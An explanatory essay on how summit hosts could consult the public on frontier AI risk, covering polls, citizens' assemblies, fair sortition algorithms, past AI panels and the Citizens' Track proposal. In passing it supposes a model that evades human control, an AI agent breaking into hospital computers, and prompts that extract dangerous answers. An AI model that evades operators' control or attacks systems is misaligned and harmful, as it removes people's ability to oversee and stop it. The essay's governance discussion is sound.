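Most people who speak at forums on frontier AI do so for a government, a company or some other organisation. The New Delhi summit admitted hundreds of thousands of ordinary visitors, but the organisers didn't ask them to work out a common view. A host that wants to know what the public thinks about frontier AI risk can commission a poll, open a consultation, ask civil society groups to speak for the public, or convene a citizens' assembly. In an assembly, ordinary people chosen by lot learn about a question, discuss it and make recommendations.

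### Four ways to ask the public

A poll is the quickest way to consult the public. A polling company puts the same questions to a sample of perhaps a thousand people, who answer immediately, often about something they have never considered. The answers can show that a worry is widespread, but they seldom show what people would do about it. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think the government urgently needs to pursue AI regulation, but agree much less on how to regulate AI or whom to trust to do it. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, thinks polls give "only broad indicators" of how the public would judge particular proposals.

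Anyone who hears about an open consultation can respond. This may bring in ideas that officials hadn't thought of, but respondents select themselves, so even ten thousand answers can come mainly from people with strong opinions and spare time. A company or campaign group can also ask its supporters to reply.

Civil society organisations speak for people who share an interest. The TUC, which helped to coordinate the open letter before Bletchley, has 48 member unions with 5.5 million workers, according to Cantwell-Corn. An organisation like that can follow a negotiation for years and keep track of ministers' earlier promises, but many people don't belong to any organisation.

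A citizens' assembly tries to recruit a fair sample of the public, as a poll does, but also gives its members time to learn. NICE, the public body that issues guidance on health treatments in England, is planning a public dialogue on AI partly to find out how views develop when people have time to reflect, which a single poll can't show. Assembly members also have no organisation's position to defend. The weakness of assemblies is that they are small. A minority that makes up 0.5 per cent of the population may well have no member in an assembly of 100, so its best chance of being heard is still through a charity that knows its problems.

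### Running an assembly

DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* divides organisers' work into stages before, during and after the meetings. A ministry due to host a summit could, for example, convene an assembly of 100 residents.

The ministry has to choose a question that members can answer in the time they have and that doesn't assume the answer. "How can our country lead the world in safe AI?" assumes the country should try to lead. "Under what conditions, if any, may a company release a model it can't reliably shut down?" lets members say never, always or something in between.

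Organisers send invitations to randomly chosen people. For an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by sex and by age from 16 upwards, according to the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Sometimes organisers have to get addresses from municipalities and can't contact every one. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), which uses data from a German assembly on nutrition, offers methods for choosing municipalities and dividing the letters among them so that, of the towns chosen, a larger one never gets fewer letters than a smaller one.

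Some groups accept invitations much more often than others, so organisers use quotas to reserve seats roughly in proportion to the population. A 40-person assembly might need between 19 and 21 women. With separate quotas for sex and age, an assembly can still have the right number of women and the right number of young people but too few young women (*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, 2020). For a subject like AI, organisers could also add a quota for attitudes to it, so that the members are not all enthusiasts.

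**Pay and support.** A cleaner who works weekends loses income by attending, and a single parent needs childcare. The ministry therefore pays members for their time, covers their travel, and provides interpreters and computers for any online meetings. Even well-funded assemblies have under-represented the working class. *Can Deliberative Participatory Fora Cure Representation Gaps in France and Germany?* rates several assemblies on an index where 1 means full representation. France's 2019–2020 climate convention scored 1 for women but 0.5 for the working class, and two German assemblies scored 0.6 for the working class.

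**Balanced evidence.** Members hear from witnesses who disagree. The ministry could let a committee choose the witnesses, with an AI company, a safety researcher and a union among its members, and let forum members ask for others. If the ministry publishes the briefing papers and recordings of the presentations, outsiders can check whether one side got most of the time.

**Facilitated discussion.** Members then talk in small groups, which had six to eight people in one of the German assemblies. A trained facilitator stops the most confident person from taking over and asks quieter members what they think, without offering an opinion of their own.

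The members write the recommendations themselves and vote on each one. A minister should know whether 95 or 52 members supported a recommendation, and why the others voted against it.

The ministry would respond publicly to the assembly's recommendations. How much it must concede depends on how much influence it promised the assembly at the start. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* notes that an assembly's role can range from purely advisory to actual power over the decision.

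### A hundred seats and 300 volunteers

The ministry writes to 10,000 people and 3 per cent accept, which gives it 300 volunteers for 100 seats. Adults without any school-leaving qualification are 20 per cent of this country's population, so their quota is 20 seats. But they are only 5 per cent of the volunteers, or 15 people, and no method of selection can fill the other five seats from these volunteers.

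If the letters went out in proportion to the population, about 2,000 reached this group and 15 people (0.75 per cent) said yes. The other 8,000 letters produced 285 volunteers, or about 3.6 per cent. The ministry could reduce the quota to 15 seats, but then the assembly would under-represent the people least likely to reply.

The ministry could instead write to more people without qualifications. At the same acceptance rate, about 670 more letters would bring five more volunteers from this group. All 20 would then be certain of a seat, while each of the other 285 volunteers would have a 28 per cent chance of one of the remaining 80. To give every volunteer the same chance, the ministry would need about 71 from the group, or roughly 7,500 extra letters. Address lists seldom record education, so it would have to write to districts where few people have qualifications, and send even more letters.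 Phone calls, home visits and a clear statement of the pay on the first page of the letter might work better, since they could raise the acceptance rate.

Using several quotas complicates the draw because every seat counts towards the totals for sex, age, region and education at once. A volunteer with an unusual combination of features may fit into few of the possible assemblies. Older computer programs filled the seats one at a time, choosing at random among the people who seemed unlikely to make a quota impossible to meet later. They usually found an assembly that met the quotas but didn't control each volunteer's chance of being selected.

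Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, tested a widely used program of this type on data from ten real assemblies. In nine of them, it gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. The largest had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so an equal draw would have given each person a 6.4 per cent chance. The program gave at least one of them a chance of 0.03 per cent or less.

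Their own algorithm works with whole assemblies. It builds a set of possible assemblies that each meet every quota, and gives each one a probability of being drawn. It adds assemblies and adjusts the probabilities until the volunteer with the lowest chance has the best chance the quotas allow, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on. Then it draws one assembly. In the largest case, the lowest chance rose to 2.6 per cent. Across all ten cases, the volunteer with the lowest chance had between 26 and 65 per cent of an equal chance. The remaining inequality comes from the quotas. With the education quota alone, and enough volunteers to fill it, the algorithm would give each of the ministry's 285 other volunteers the same 28 per cent chance.

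*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) finds that this approach has a drawback. Many different sets of odds for whole assemblies give each person the same chance of selection, so details of the software can determine which people are likely to serve together. The paper instead proposes drawing a group at random, rejecting it if it breaks a quota, and repeating until a group meets them all. This procedure is easy to understand but would take a computer impractically long, so the paper offers a faster version.

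When few people from a group volunteer, each of them is much more likely to be selected, which gives other volunteers a reason to lie about their education or age. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) tries to reduce this problem. Selection algorithms can only be fair to people who volunteer, though. In the ministry's case, 9,700 people didn't accept, and if they care less about AI or distrust the government more, an assembly that meets every quota may still differ from the public.

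### Panels and consultations on AI so far

Organisers have tried several of these methods on AI since 2023, and few of the results had a formal route to a decision.

| Process | Participants | Method | Link to a government decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, London, 2023 | 11 | Chosen by lot; four days of talks and discussion | None |
| Consultation before the Paris summit, 2024 | Over 10,000 people and about 200 organisations | Open to anyone; online proposals and votes, plus expert submissions | Part of the summit's preparations; no duty to answer |
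| Belgian citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 | Chosen by lot; three weekends | Belgian government convened it; no duty for EU leaders to act |
| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | About 1,000 a round, from dozens of countries | Online surveys in which people also rate one another's answers | None |
| Citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | Chosen by lot, after a survey of 734 residents | None |
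| European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience, 2026 | About 150 | Chosen by lot; three sessions over three months | European Commission convened it and says the results will inform its work |

The People's Panel came closest to the first AI summit. The campaign group Connected by Data arranged for 11 people to follow the AI Fringe, a series of public talks in London during the week of the Bletchley summit. The panel's recommendations included an international AI body that included citizens, and training for people whose work would change. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023), the panel members were glad that speakers talked about jobs, education and elections, and that the Bletchley Declaration acknowledged the importance of AI safety.

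The bulletin came out on 3 November, the day after the summit ended, so the governments there could not have used it. The panel's eleven members are too few to represent a country, since a group that makes up a fifth of the population would have only two seats. The panel is better evidence that people without expertise can write sensible recommendations in four days than it is of what the British public wanted.

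The Paris consultation had far more participants, who could submit proposals online and vote on other people's. They broadly supported stronger rules and oversight. But they had chosen to take part, so their votes are not a reliable measure of world opinion. Patel and Wilson (2025) complained afterwards in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that the summit had included very few public voices.

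Belgium convened a full citizens' assembly during its presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024. The 60 members wrote nine messages for European leaders, who were about to agree their priorities for the next five years. The timing was better than in London because the messages could arrive before the decision. But the leaders' priorities ranged from defence to farming, and 60 Belgians could not claim to speak for the other 26 countries.

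The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that was on the Bletchley guest list, runs the Global Dialogues. It repeats them every few months, so it can track changes in opinion, which a single assembly can't do. In some rounds, participants trusted AI chatbots more than the companies that make them. However, participants need an internet connection and an account with a recruitment service, and they spend far less time on the questions than assembly members do.

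The Swiss assembly made 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. A university organised the assembly, so no ministry had to reply to them. But the 2027 summit will be in Geneva, in the region the members came from, and its hosts could respond to the proposals without organising another assembly.

Of the AI cases in the table, the European Commission's panel had the clearest official recipient. Its members, from all 27 EU countries, handed 23 recommendations to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the Commission will use them in its work on "democratic resilience". But AI was only one of about ten subjects, and a promise that recommendations will "inform" policy is hard to check. NICE has been more specific about how it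 will use its planned dialogue. It expects the results to affect how it communicates its AI guidance and how it thinks about evidence, both of which it controls.

None of these has had nearly as much influence as the Irish assemblies that the national legislature commissioned. Flanigan and colleagues note that two of those assemblies led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and of abortion. In both cases voters made the final decision in a referendum, so politicians couldn't quietly drop it.

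### The Citizens' Track and frontier risk

The Citizens' Track on AI, launched in Geneva during the week of the UN Dialogue, is an attempt to create such a route for international forums. Its supporters published a white paper on 6 July 2026 and held a launch roundtable the next day, with co-organisers that included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly (Connected by Data, 2026). Participants discussed how a track might work, but no panel of citizens deliberated there.

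University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes the plan as having three parts: engagement by the international forums themselves, community assemblies around the world, and "docking points" that connect the two. A docking point would be a fixed place in a forum's procedure for officials to hear and respond to the assemblies' conclusions. The organisers hope to support hundreds of community assemblies and to have docking points at the next UN Dialogue and the Geneva summit, according to the Global Network Initiative. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, asks political leaders to commit to these and funders to pay for the assemblies and the connecting institutions. In September the project was still designing a toolkit for the local assemblies (Citizens' Track on AI).

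The organisers want each community to adapt recruitment and discussion to local customs. That should bring in people who would never answer a letter from a ministry, but it also prevents officials from adding up the results. If 60 of 100 assemblies want a ban on some use of AI, that doesn't show that 60 per cent of the public does, because one assembly may be a village meeting and another, in a different country, a random sample. The assemblies could still tell a summit what people in many places have experienced and fear.

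Citizens' deliberation specifically on frontier risk is still mostly at the proposal stage. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, made the most ambitious proposal in September 2026, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They compare AI companies and governments to hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone keeps their post. A hunter who stops trusting the others will leave to chase a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Similarly, a company or country might prefer that everyone slow down, but will race if it expects its rivals to.

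On this view, each side lacks assurance, which would require a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness that all sides believe. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own thresholds can't reassure a rival government. They want a global citizens' assembly that is independent of both the companies and national governments.

An assembly might help with part of this, because a recommendation from randomly chosen people in many countries would be hard to dismiss as an American or Chinese manoeuvre. But its members couldn't inspect data centres themselves and would depend on the same inspectors whom governments distrust. If the two governments see the situation as a stag hunt, inspections may be enough without an assembly. If either would rather lead even if its rival would stop, the assembly could embarrass it but not change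 its incentives.

### Whether ordinary people can deal with the subject

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that assemblies decide what a society values and how much risk it will bear. This narrower task is its answer to critics who doubt that a hundred people with no training can judge a technology that divides experts. Suppose a new model could shorten drug research by years, but independent testers can't rule out that it would evade human control. An engineer can explain how the tests work, but that explanation doesn't settle whether faster cures are worth the risk. Companies already make this judgement when they write "acceptable" into their safety frameworks.

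The division between facts and values is less clear for frontier risk than for abortion or marriage. Members would want to know how likely a disaster is, and scientists have no reliable figure. Members could still make a conditional recommendation, such as no release until outside testers have shown that operators can shut the model down. Specialists would judge whether a particular test had shown this.

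**Framing** is a more serious problem, because whoever sets the question and picks the witnesses can steer the result without saying anything false. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, another post on the same forum, raises the concern that AI safety wouldn't come up by default in most assemblies outside a few countries. It compares this to a hypothetical world climate assembly in the early 1970s, which might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait. Governments could have cited that conclusion for decades. Rights groups could fear the opposite, an assembly whose organisers care mainly about extinction and call no witnesses on surveillance.

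The level of agreement in a public deliberation can depend heavily on which statements people respond to. In *vTaiwan's Recursive Public*, an online deliberation held in 2023 with OpenAI funding, 307 of 389 statements about the global agenda for AI got at least 70 per cent agreement. Only two of the 51 statements that a youth group posed about regional and cultural differences reached that level. The participants and subjects differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of framing. But an organiser who wants to announce a consensus can evidently make one more likely by asking about general priorities.

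Framing also limits a much larger scheme described in Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*. AI companies could use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people the same question in the same week, a reach no government could match. The essay suggests that the heads of these companies may be best placed to run a global deliberation. But the companies would be using their own models to interview the public about what limits it wants on the companies' products.

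### Cost, speed and secrets

The French climate convention cost about €5.4 million for 150 members and nine months of meetings. Switzerland plans to spend roughly that much on the main event of the Geneva summit, so adding a similar convention would nearly double the cost for a host with a similar budget. Britain spent £27.7 million on the Bletchley summit, and less than a fifth of that would have paid for a convention of this size. Smaller assemblies cost less, but a host that saves on members' pay or interpreters will lose the people who were hardest to recruit.

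An assembly can take less than nine months. One of the German assemblies held ten online meetings in under six weeks in early 2021, and the European Commission's panel finished in three months. Recruitment adds several weeks. But an assembly is still too slow to respond to an emergency, such as an AI agent breaking into hospital computers. The forum essay suggests that members should set limits in advance and leave officials to apply them in an emergency. That works only if the members foresaw roughly the right kind of emergency, so the host would have to reconvene them, or recruit new members, as the models change.

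A citizens' assembly can't take up some questions because they depend on secret information. Members can't see the prompts that get dangerous answers out of a model, but they don't need them to decide who should test models or whether a company may release one that failed. They do need to know that such prompts exist and how often testers find them. Officials summarizing the evidence for members could leave out awkward facts by calling them secret, and members would have no way to tell. One remedy is to let a few legislators from opposing parties, or a judge, see the full evidence and confirm that the summary is fair. This arrangement is plausible but unproven, because citizens' assemblies have little experience with classified material.

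### A panel for the whole world

The hardest objection for an international forum is that there is no single global public. People in Brazil, China and Norway share no government, language or news media that would let them argue with one another. The Global Assembly, which a group of organisations held for the 2021 UN climate conference in Glasgow, is the best test of whether choosing participants by lottery can overcome this problem.

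The organisers first picked 100 points on the map by lottery, with better odds for more populated places. Local organisations near each point then found several candidates, and a second lottery picked one from each place, with quotas for sex, age, education and attitudes to climate change. The 100 members came from 49 countries. They met online for about eleven weeks with interpreters, and local hosts helped those who had no computer or reliable connection.

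In practical terms it worked. People with very different schooling and languages agreed on a declaration that called for, among other things, laws against ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature. They presented it in Glasgow on 1 November 2021.

The assembly represented the world's population only roughly. It had 100 seats for almost eight billion people, or one for every 80 million or so. Based on population alone, India and China would each get about 18 seats, while a country the size of Kenya would get less than one. About three-quarters of the world's countries had no member. An assembly ten times larger would be slightly more representative, but it would cost more and still leave out most small countries.

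Its influence was weaker still. Governments had not commissioned the assembly, negotiators had no duty to answer its declaration, and members presented it after the conference had begun. This suggests that the lack of anyone who has agreed to listen is a bigger obstacle to a worldwide panel than selecting members by lottery or working across languages. Some of the same people have since set up a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly. The Geneva Graduate Institute describes a first citizens' track on climate, launched at the 2025 conference in Brazil, as a model for AI.

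Europe has come closer to deliberation by an international public. The EU's Conference on the Future of Europe in 2021 and 2022 combined four panels of 200 randomly chosen people with national panels and a multilingual website, and 700,000 people took part in its events, according to Fortune (2023). But the EU has a parliament and a Commission that can turn a recommendation into law, and AI summits have no equivalent institutions.

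Regional panels may therefore suit the summits better than one world assembly. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes an option called deliberative review, in which panels in several regions meet before a summit and send delegates to it. A panel of a hundred people from East Africa could include reasonable numbers of Kenyans, Rwandans and Tanzanians, and would need far fewer languages than a world assembly. If panels in five regions independently asked for the same safeguard, a host could not easily attribute the request to one culture or one set of witnesses.

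### What a summit host would have to do

The host would have to start consulting the public before it sets the summit's priorities. The British government fixed Bletchley's objectives eight weeks beforehand, and the Swiss published their priorities for Geneva more than ten months ahead. Panels that need two months for recruitment and three for meetings should therefore begin well over a year before the summit. It is too late to do this for Geneva, but a panel that met from January to April 2027 could still comment on the programme and the draft outcome document. The United Arab Emirates, which is due to host in 2028, has time to ask the public what the summit should be about.

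The host would also have to publish the recommendations in the members' own words, along with the votes, on the day the members finish. If officials first summarize the recommendations by theme, as they did with the events before Bletchley, readers can't tell what was left out.

The host government would then have to answer each recommendation in writing, before governments finish the outcome document. Suppose the panels recommend that no company release a frontier model until outside testers have checked that operators can shut it down. The host might reply that it accepts this for models on sale in its own country, that it has proposed a sentence on it to the other governments, and that it will report whether the final document includes that sentence. It might instead refuse and explain why. It can't commit the United States or China, but it can publish their replies or record that they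 sent none.

A written answer doesn't force a government to do what the members want. President Macron promised to pass on the French climate convention's proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. But the proposals were public, so the members could compare them with the government's bill. They met again in February 2021 and gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had acted on their proposals.
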